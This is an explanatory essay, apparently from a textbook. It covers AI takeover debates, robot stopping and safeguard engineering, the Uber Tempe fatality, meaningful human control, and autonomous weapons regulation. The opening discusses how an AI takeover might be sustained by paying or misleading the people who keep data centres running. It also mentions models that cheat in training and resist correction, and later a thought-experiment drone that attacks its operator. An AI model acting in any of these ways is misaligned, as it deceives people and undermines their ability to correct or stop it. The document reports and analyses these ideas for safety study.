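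Any permanent takeover would also be difficult because AI depends on physical work that people do. It runs on chips in data centres, and people mine the metals, repair the power lines and replace the broken parts. A system that drove these people away would soon stop working unless robots could take over all their jobs, which today's robots can't. But people might keep the data centres running because the system paid or misled them, or because they depended on it. This objection is therefore stronger against scenarios in which AI suddenly wipes out humanity than against those in which people slowly lose their influence.

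### Which disagreements are about facts?

Surveys confirm that experts disagree, but they do not provide a reliable probability. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but 10% when a different group considered only cases caused by people's inability to control AI. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its true probability cannot be higher, which suggests that many respondents were probably guessing.

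Some of the disagreement is about facts that people could in principle establish, including whether models that learn to cheat in training go on to resist correction in general, whether AI is becoming much better than people at tasks such as persuasion, how much misbehaviour escapes monitoring, and how quickly organisations give up decisions they can't easily take back.

New evidence may not lead people to agree quickly, because they start from different assumptions. Suppose two people agree that incidents like OpenAI's are three times as likely in a world heading for a permanent loss of control as in one that isn't. After such an incident, the one who had put the chance of permanent loss at 1% should raise it to about 3%, and the one who had put it at 20% should raise it to about 43%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between their estimates would have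 grown from 19 percentage points to 40.

They may still agree about what to do. If a safety measure would halve the chance of permanent loss but sacrifice 0.5% of everything at stake, a simple comparison of average gains and losses favors it when the chance is above 1%. Both of them should therefore support it, but someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should not. Whether a real measure would halve the risk is also a factual question, and often a hard one.

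Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same probability. Uuk and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against irreversible harm. They think the weak evidence justifies a sustained effort to get better evidence, but not short-term alarm. Critics of precaution can answer that people also die if delay holds up medical research, and that regulators who spend time on a hypothetical disaster have less for fraud and discrimination that are already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into helping society withstand harm from AI and recover from it. This resilience helps against many dangers, so its value depends less on who is right about this one, but it helps least in the case that most worries the other side, where people could not recover.

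## How are physical robots kept stoppable?

A factory robot can injure someone before anyone can reach the emergency stop button, so engineers rely on several other safeguards first. They limit the robot's speed and force, keep people at a distance and confine the machine to an area. They also have someone watch it, and they decide in advance what it will do if its radio link fails. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the emergency stop to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures" and not a substitute for them.

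### Speed, force and fences

A moving robot's energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter and lets the same brakes stop the robot in a quarter of the distance. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, limits a robot to 250 millimetres a second while someone programs it by hand from inside its fence. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, also limits the force on each part of the body. For example, a robot may press on someone's chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, but on the abdomen with only 110.

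These limits protect people only if the software that plans the robot's work cannot raise them. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to block any change to safety settings that could create danger, whether it comes from an operator or from the machine's own learning.

At 250 millimetres a second, an arm takes eight seconds to move two metres, which is too slow for most factory work. Fast, heavy robots therefore work behind fences, and opening the gate stops the robot. If someone could get through the gate and reach the arm before it stopped, the gate has to stay locked until the danger is over. Where goods pass in and out all day, engineers often replace the gate with a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when something breaks one. These measures do little to protect a worker who is already inside the fence, as many of those who died during maintenance were.

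### How far away is far enough?

A light curtain is useless if someone can walk through it and reach the robot before the robot has stopped. Engineers calculate the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger with the formula

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*.

*K* is the speed at which a person approaches, *T* is the time from when they break a beam to when the robot stops moving, and *C* allows for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them. The standard value of *K* for walking is 1.6 metres per second. If the robot stops half a second after the beam is broken, the distance is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres, plus *C*.

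In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) calculate *C* for a light curtain, in millimetres, as 8 × (*d* - 14), where *d* is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If *d* is 30 millimetres, *C* is 128 millimetres, and the curtain has to stand about 0.93 metres from the danger. Every extra tenth of a second the robot takes to stop adds 16 centimetres, so a curtain that was far enough away when the robot was new may be too close once the robot's brakes have worn.

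The formula comes from the standard ISO 13855, which has a new edition. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, the 2024 version is

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *DDS* + *Z*.

*DDS* is the new name for *C*. It covers reaching over, through and under the beams, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. *Z* is an extra allowance for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. Engineers start with a *K* of 2 metres per second, the speed of a moving hand, but may use the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second if the result exceeds half a metre. In this example the hand speed gives a full metre, so they may use the walking speed. The 0.8 metres therefore still holds under the current edition, but the allowances added to it may be larger.

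All this assumes the danger stays where it is. Suppose a wheeled robot is driving towards the person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.4 seconds. It travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking, so the required distance rises from 0.8 to 1.1 metres before allowances. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024) lists a calculation for mobile machines among the changes from the 2010 edition. Pilz's version of the calculation adds a term for the distance the robot travels, with an extra amount in case the robot was speeding up when the person appeared.

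Walking robots need much more room. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain guarded the open side. The table shows how long each stage of a stop could take.

| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| The curtain detects a person | 0.011 s |
| The safety controller reads the signal | 0.010 s |
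| The controller decides to stop the robot | 0.040 s |
| The radio message reaches the robot | 0.039 s |
| The robot processes the message | 0.020 s |
| The robot stops walking and stands still | 1.0 s |

The total is 1.12 seconds, nearly all of it for the robot to come to a standstill. At walking speed, a person covers 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell. If the robot also kept walking towards the person at 1 metre per second until the last moment, the gap between them would shrink by 2.9 metres. Ding and colleagues therefore limit how fast the robot walks and where it may go.

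### Boundaries in software

A geofence uses software instead of a physical barrier to limit where a machine may go. The machine compares its position with a stored boundary and stops or turns back before reaching it. A faster machine has to start stopping farther from the boundary. A warehouse robot that drives at 2 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 0.6 metres to react and 1 metre to brake. If its estimate of its own position can be 0.2 metres out, it has to start stopping 1.8 metres from the boundary. A drone needs a wider margin because wind pushes it and satellite positions can be several metres out.

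A geofence fails if the machine's location data is wrong, and whoever controls the software can remove it. In January 2025, the drone maker DJI stopped enforcing no-fly zones in the United States and replaced them with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that the control systems of autonomous machines on the ground keep them from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". A geofence can enforce the limit on movement, but a limit on the task is harder to program. For example, a robot could stack boxes in front of a fire exit without leaving its permitted area.

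### Why watching is a weak safeguard

A supervisor can notice what sensors miss, such as a robot putting medicines on the wrong shelf. But people notice less the longer they watch. In experiments reported by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter over the next hour and a half. Supervising a robot is harder in one respect, because dangerous faults are much rarer than Mackworth's double steps and seldom look alike.

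A supervisor who notices a problem also needs time to take control. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published a driving simulator study in which 26 drivers had to take back control from an automated car when a signal told them to. Half of them needed more than about 4.6 seconds, or about 6 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took around 26 seconds. The drivers would probably have been faster in an emergency, since nothing urgent was happening in the study. But they had a signal to alert them, which a supervisor may not have.

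In 4.6 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 4.6 metres. The light curtain in the Siemens cell responds in 11 milliseconds, however long it has been monitoring. Machines are therefore better at catching errors that develop in less than a few seconds, while people are better at catching those that develop over minutes. The Machinery Regulation partly reflects this by directing manufacturers to avoid designs that make an operator concentrate on monitoring for long periods. A company that relies on one person to watch a screen all day has therefore made a design mistake.

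### When the link fails

If a supervisor controls a robot by radio, someone has to decide beforehand what it should do if the link fails. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a routine such as flying home. European drone rules from 2019 require many models to have a reliable and predictable way to regain a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others.

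Engineers usually design the robot to stop when it loses contact with its controller. The controller sends a message at regular intervals, and a timer on the robot, called a watchdog, triggers the stop if the next message is late. The robot can therefore stop even if a stop command can't reach it. In the Siemens cell, the robot waited at most 0.192 seconds for a message. Ding and colleagues cut the connection in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point or disconnecting an antenna, and tried each three times. The robot came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

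The routine also has to keep working when the link comes back. The Navy's Fire Scout helicopter apparently dropped its return routine because a command arrived just as the routine was about to start. The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover aircraft like the Fire Scout, but it does cover a similar fault in machines on the ground. Losing or regaining a connection must not create a dangerous situation or prevent a machine from completing a stop that someone has already ordered.

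A robot shouldn't always stop immediately. If it is holding a heavy part above a conveyor, for example, it may need to put the part down first. Gill-Lakhowal argues in *Physical AI Safety* (2026) that companies should approve exit states in advance, meaning suitable ways for an autonomous robot to finish when it loses its permission to act.

### Three ways to stop

The standard EN 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

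- category 0 cuts the power at once;
- category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a halt and then cuts it;
- category 2 uses the power to bring the machine to a halt and leaves it on.

A separate standard, ISO 13850, allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. For an industrial arm, cutting the power at once is very dependable. Electricity holds the arm's brakes open, and springs close them when the power goes, so the brakes don't depend on software to close. In a Siemens design that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, two monitored switches cut the power. Their chance of failing dangerously is about 1.45 in a billion per hour, which is equivalent to one dangerous failure in roughly 79,000 years of continuous running.

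A walking robot stays upright only because its software keeps adjusting its legs. If someone cuts the power, the joints go limp and the robot falls, possibly onto that person. Stopping it too abruptly with the power on can also topple it. If the robot is told to stop while one foot is in the air, it generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still.

For such robots, a safe stop therefore means standing still under power, which requires the balancing software to keep working. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". They could use established methods to assess everything up to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller, but not the robot's response, because its balancing software runs on an ordinary computer and nobody has established how often it fails. They tentatively compare the robot's stop to category 1. Category 2 seems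 to fit better as long as the robot stays standing with the power on, but it is not an accepted form of emergency stop. A robot that sat down and then cut its own power would meet the definition of category 1, but it would need more time and clear floor space.

Whether such a stop works also depends on what the robot is doing. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Sun, Pan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens studied a G1 that took an object from a conveyor, carried it across the room and put it down. Its stop routine made it stand upright with its arms in a set position. The researchers recorded the robot at work, loaded moments from the recordings into a simulator and ran the stop routine from each one. The stop failed from about 35% of these moments. When it failed, the robot usually stayed upright, but its arms hit something on the way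 to the set position because the routine didn't account for nearby objects.

Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to recognise moments when an attempt to stop would fail, so that the robot could stop before it reached one. On recordings it had not seen, the network correctly identified 94.1% of these moments, but only 70.0% of the moments when a stop would succeed. A robot using the network would often stop unnecessarily and still miss about one in 17 dangerous moments.

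In simulation, a more cautious setting raised detection of the dangerous moments to 99.4%, and Sun and colleagues argue that a rate above 99% meets SIL 2, an industrial grade of reliability. That claim goes too far, because the figure comes from one task in a simulator. Detection under the normal setting also fell from about 89% to 75% when the researchers increased the friction of the simulated floor, which made the feet grip and the robot tip over. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, write that a monitor of this kind can reduce the risk but cannot support a safety certificate by itself.

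### What the rules require, and from when

Ordinary industrial robots are covered by detailed rules in ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robots and the other covers the cells and production lines around them. According to The Robot Report, the revision incorporates the requirements for working beside people that used to be in ISO/TS 15066, and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety. The new edition also divides robots into two classes with different reliability requirements for their safety functions, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. The United States has adopted a matching standard.

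Following an ISO standard is voluntary, but in the EU, a machine that follows a standard on the official list is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety, reports that ISO 10218:2025 joined the list on 7 September 2026. That listing is under the old Machinery Directive, which has only weeks left, so the standard will need a new listing to give manufacturers the same presumption under the replacement law.

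That law is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Some guides still give 14 January, the original date before an official correction. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* points out that manufacturers get no period in which they can choose between the two laws. A machine put on the market on 19 January has to meet the Directive, and one put on the market a day later has to meet the Regulation.

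The Regulation adds duties for autonomous machines. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record its decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. An outside body must assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Under a change made in July 2026, the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will also apply to machines through this Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must add these requirements to the Regulation by 2 August 2028, and that their effect will depend on what it writes.

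The Regulation's requirements for stopping safely are hard for walking robots to meet. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, which rules out just cutting a walking robot's power near people. A power failure must not create a dangerous situation either, but a walking robot will fall if its battery fails. When a requirement can't yet be fully met, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as current technology permits. Standards and assessors will determine how close a humanoid must come.

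No finished international standard explains how to keep a robot stoppable if it needs active control to balance. Prather observes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards assume static machines that work apart from people. ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively balance, and by June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots steered entirely by remote control, so it would not have applied to the humanoids that kicked children at public shows in China. Engineers also have yet to agree on some basics. According to The Robot Report, an IEEE study group wanted standards bodies to develop ways to measure a robot's stability and test how it responds to a fall.

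China has moved faster on humanoids. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes China's HEIS 2026 as the only complete national standard for them. In that account, North American rules certify the workplace where a robot operates, while the Chinese standard certifies the robot's intelligence. Such a certificate could still apply when the robot moves to a new site, but it may reveal little about whether that site leaves enough room to stop. The comparison comes from a trade website, so it is weak evidence of how the Chinese tests work.

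On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry also published a draft of a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) reports that the robot makers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped to write it, and that the public has until 9 December to comment. Robots would have to keep identifying themselves as machines, and a single click would turn off their emotional mode. This would change how a robot behaves towards its user, but it would not stop a moving arm. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft also calls for tamper-proof identity numbers, which could help investigators establish which robot injured someone.

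### Where learned behaviour breaks the assumptions

These rules work best for machines that do the same thing every time. For example, engineers who measure the stopping time *T* in the distance formula may use the longest of ten measurements, as Pilz explains. Ten are probably enough for an arm with mechanical brakes, whose stops differ little under the same load. But a walking robot might learn to balance in a way that makes one stop in 50 much slower than the rest, perhaps because it was in the middle of a step. The chance that ten tests all miss the slow stop would then be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Engineers can look for the worst case by ordering a stop at every point in the robot's stride, but they have to know which conditions matter.

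Reliability figures have a similar problem. Engineers can estimate how often a switch fails because they have measured how quickly switches wear out. Learned software instead fails when it meets a situation its training did not prepare it for, and every copy tends to fail in the same situation. Its failure rate per hour therefore depends on how often such situations occur, which may differ greatly between a test hall and a busy warehouse.

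The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess risks before they sell a machine. If the machine will keep learning, the assessment has to cover hazards they can foresee from the ways they intend its behaviour to change. This is reasonable, but it leaves out changes that nobody intended. Such an assessment could miss a case like Porter's care home robot, which hurt a resident after adapting to him. The Regulation does limit the harm by requiring that learning never takes the machine outside its safety settings. It is less clear how the rules on "self-evolving" behaviour apply to a neural network that learned everything at the factory and no longer changes. Such a network is easier to test than one that keeps learning, but it may be just as hard to understand.

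With a wheeled robot, engineers can avoid much of this problem by keeping learned software out of the parts that stop it. Sun and colleagues' humanoid did not allow that separation, because the routine that brought it to a stand was itself learned. Until someone can show how often such routines fail, people around a walking robot will have to rely mainly on keeping their distance, and on the robot being too slow or too light to hurt them badly if it falls.

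## How much control over autonomous machines should people keep?

A humanoid robot's learned balancing routine could fail in a way that no test revealed, causing the robot to fall on a bystander. Its engineers may truthfully say they could not have foreseen the fall, and its operator may truthfully say she could not have stopped it. Engineers can make such accidents rarer, but they can't settle who should be responsible for the ones that still happen, or which tasks are too dangerous to give to a machine that nobody fully controls.

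### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning may lack the knowledge and control that responsibility usually requires. In one of his examples, a lift system learns how to serve a tall office building and one day leaves a business executive stuck on an upper floor. The programmers gave the lift its ability to learn but not the rule that stranded him, and the building's manager only switched it on. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

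There is little point in blaming the lift. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, draws on the philosopher Margaret Boden, who measures a machine's autonomy by how far its behaviour comes from its own experience, from mechanisms it has generated itself, and from its ability to reflect on and change those mechanisms. This standard is stricter than working without human input, but a lift that learns partly meets it. Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent would also have to arrive at a plan for its own life and revise it in response to evidence. A lift has no such plan, so punishing it would not frustrate anything it wants.

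Courts can make someone pay without deciding who was to blame. A 2024 European Union directive requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. This could help the injured bystander, but compensation doesn't settle whether anyone should have acted differently.

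The gap is also narrower than Matthias suggested. A dog's owner cannot predict when it will bite, but she is still to blame if she knows it is aggressive and lets it run loose in a playground. Porter's argument about the care home robot similarly traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate the task. If the risk they took was small and they had good reasons for taking it, perhaps nobody is to blame for the injury, but that is also true of many accidents with ordinary machines.

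### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Nyholm notes that this was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

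The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 and reconstructed the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and began a one-second pause before acting |
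| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. They had added the pause because false alarms made the car brake unnecessarily. They had also disabled the emergency braking built in by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, to keep it from interfering with their own software.

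The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second, and was about 110 metres from Herzberg when it detected her. A driver who took a second and a half to react, and then braked hard enough to slow by 7 metres per second every second, would have stopped in about 57 metres. Starting to brake that hard even 1.2 seconds before the impact would have cut the speed of the collision from 39 miles an hour to about 17.

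Nyholm writes that the safety driver seems not to have had enough control to prevent the death. But the Board found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

A checklist from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), which promotes the laws of war, helps explain the disagreement. It requires a person supervising an autonomous system to be aware of the situation and to have enough time and a means to intervene. Vasquez had a brake pedal and more than five seconds, but she wasn't aware of the danger. Uber had made this failure more likely. It had cut the staff in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and the Board criticised it for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. Mackworth's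 experiments had shown seventy years earlier how quickly attention fades when people watch for rare events.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in her position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the operator nearest the accident similarly absorbs blame that might otherwise reach the company.

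This case is a poor example of the responsibility gap, though people often cite it as one. People at Uber chose the pause, the disabled brakes and the single driver, so explaining them doesn't require any mysterious learned behaviour. The difficulty was that responsibility was spread over many people, only one of whom was prosecuted.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

Putting a person behind the wheel did not give people enough control over the car. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had already met this problem, and in 2013 the British group Article 36 began to demand "meaningful human control" over attacks, without saying exactly what would make control meaningful. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), adapting a theory about when people are responsible for their own actions. It has two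 conditions:

- *Tracking*: the machine's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in the machine's design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for these.

Neither condition requires anyone to be steering. A car with no driver could meet both, while a car with a driver could fail both.

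Uber's car failed at tracking the relevant human reasons. Everyone involved had a strong reason not to hit people, wherever they were crossing, but the software treated people differently when they were away from a marked crossing. The one-second pause did respond to a human reason, stopping the car from braking at shadows, but it gave that priority over the far more important reason not to hit people.

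The tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez knew she was supposed to watch the road and people would blame her if she didn't, but she may not have known how the pause worked. The engineers who designed the pause understood it but may not have thought of themselves as answerable for what happened on a particular street. The condition isn't met if different people each have half of the required understanding, even though a court could question many people.

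The same conditions apply to weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Such a weapon does this by comparing what its sensors detect with a general description of a target, such as the shape or heat of a tank. By this definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, but a drone that only navigates by itself or follows a target that a person has picked is not.

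Suppose an army sends a drone to circle over a road and attack anything that looks like a military transport. In the morning, enemy soldiers travel along the road in a borrowed civilian bus, and the army adds the bus to the drone's targets. By the afternoon, the bus is carrying schoolchildren again. Attacking it would now be wrong because of who is on board, which the drone's sensors do not measure, so the drone fails at tracking. It may also fail at tracing if the officer who launched it doesn't know what it can mistake for a target, and the programmers who do know didn't know where she would use it.

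A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is less likely to hit civilians by mistake, because few civilian objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. But missile defences can still make mistakes. In 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both of its crew, although soldiers were supervising the battery.

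The main objection to the two conditions is that they are hard to test. Engineers can measure how long a robot takes to stop, but no instrument measures whether it responds to moral reasons. People's reasons may also conflict. Uber's managers wanted a smooth ride, Herzberg wanted to cross the road, and a car cannot respond fully to both. Someone has to decide which reasons are relevant before anyone can test whether the car responds to them.

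Testers can run a partial check by changing a morally important fact and seeing whether the machine's behaviour changes. They could put a dummy on a crossing, then move it 100 metres down the road. A car that brakes only on the crossing fails the test. But testers have to think of the fact first, and showing reliability takes many trials. Even with no failures, they would need about 3,000 trials to be 95% confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 times, and those trials would cover only one kind of situation.

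Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tried to turn the theory into properties that designers could check. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A company could check this before an accident by writing down what it expects of each operator and measuring whether people can do it. By that standard, Uber gave Vasquez far more responsibility than most people could have handled night after night. The properties are therefore more useful for finding faults in a design than for certifying it.

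### Why the Red Cross wants unpredictable weapons banned

The ICRC has recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons since May 2021, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*. Its 2026 position paper sets out the legal reasoning:

1. The laws of war prohibit weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.
2. People have to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they can't hand this judgement to a machine.
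3. An autonomous weapon selects its targets after its user has activated it, so the user has to make the judgement beforehand.
4. She must therefore consider every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active.
5. If nobody can understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do, she cannot do this. Using it would be "tantamount to blind firing".

Under this argument, an autonomous weapon can surprise its user and still be lawful. The user of any such weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit or when, just as AlphaGo's team didn't know its next move but still kept it under control. But she does need to know that whatever it hits will be a lawful target.

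Limits on how long and where an autonomous weapon operates help because they give it fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles that pass it, and 200 pass every hour. If the weapon is active for ten minutes, about 33 vehicles pass and the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 3%. Over ten hours, 2,000 vehicles pass and the chance rises to about 86%. The weapon is equally reliable in both cases, but in the second the officer who activates it can no longer expect it to attack only lawful targets.

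The ICRC is most worried about weapons that continue to learn after activation, and about complex swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as a range of probabilities. It concludes that weapons of this kind that use machine learning would probably be unlawful by nature. This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Artillery shells also scatter at random around their target, and armies may lawfully fire them because they know how widely the shells scatter. The danger comes from probabilities that are unknown or that change after testing.

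The demand that people be able to explain a weapon's behaviour is also debatable. A neural network might recognise tanks more accurately than any soldier, even if no one could explain how. If it also made fewer mistakes in combat, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. But peacetime tests cannot fully establish how it would perform in combat, because an enemy will try to deceive it, hack it or disguise objects. Someone who can explain why a network identifies an object as a tank has a better chance of guessing how it might be fooled.

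The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and soldiers can gain or lose that protection within seconds. A raised arm may mean surrender or the start of a throw, and a weapon that relies on a general description of its target can't reliably tell which.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians, and supervision by people who can step in and switch the weapon off. Most of these limits resemble current military practice. Armies mainly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and almost always with an operator watching. The ICRC fears that this restraint is weakening as armies develop swarms and drones that search for targets.

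### What American policy requires

The United States regulates its own autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a person may exercise that judgement when deciding to launch the weapon. Contrary to a common belief, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

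The directive's engineering requirements are more specific. Realistic tests must show that a weapon works as its users expect, even against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions if it can't. Designers must reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

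Good tests under these rules would have stopped the drone in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment, because a weapon that attacks its operator isn't working as expected. But the officials who apply the rules have a lot of room to decide what "appropriate" means, and they work for the government that wants the weapons.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Pentagon leaders issued guidance two months after Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, proposed the command.

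### The compromise in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

By July 2026, a group of government experts had drafted possible rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but found two important things missing. The draft does not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer limits targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. That limit, which was in earlier versions, would have ruled out the borrowed bus as a target.

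| | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Experts' draft (July 2026) | What the ICRC wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Must work as expected in realistic tests | Banned if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects | Banned |
| Weapons that target people | Allowed, usually after senior review | Not specifically banned | Banned |
| Other targets | Any lawful target | Any lawful target | Only objects that are military by nature |
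| People's role | "Appropriate" judgement | Judgement and control, with specific measures | Supervision, with the power to intervene and deactivate |
| Legal force | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it | Undecided | Binding treaty |

Before the treaty's review conference in November, Peru's ambassador proposed two years of negotiations, with 15 days of talks each year. A group of seven states had wanted 25 days of talks and a draft treaty within one year, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

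On 21 November 2026, the UN arms conference gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

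Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have to produce a text instead of just discussing one. But states that oppose binding rules can still block them in 2028, because the same consensus requirement applies.

### For and against binding rules

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters in Geneva. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes them as states that either support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. In October, 163 countries had voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, but voting for a resolution is a much smaller commitment for a government than accepting limits on its own weapons.

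Supporters argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war for people who choose their targets. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians but do not specify how long a weapon may search for a target alone, or how large an area it may cover. The ICRC (2026) adds that clear rules would spare arms developers legal risks and costly redesigns. It also points out that governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely, which is easier than taking away a weapon that armies already depend on.

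The United States prefers voluntary standards. Russia raised procedural objections and says the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper, it argued that humanitarian concerns have to be balanced against states' defence interests.

Militaries have real reasons to want weapons that can act without human approval. An enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely controlled drone, which then becomes useless unless it can continue by itself. An incoming missile may also reach a ship before a sailor could approve each defensive shot. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't panic or take revenge. This is possible, but a machine also follows an unlawful order without hesitation.

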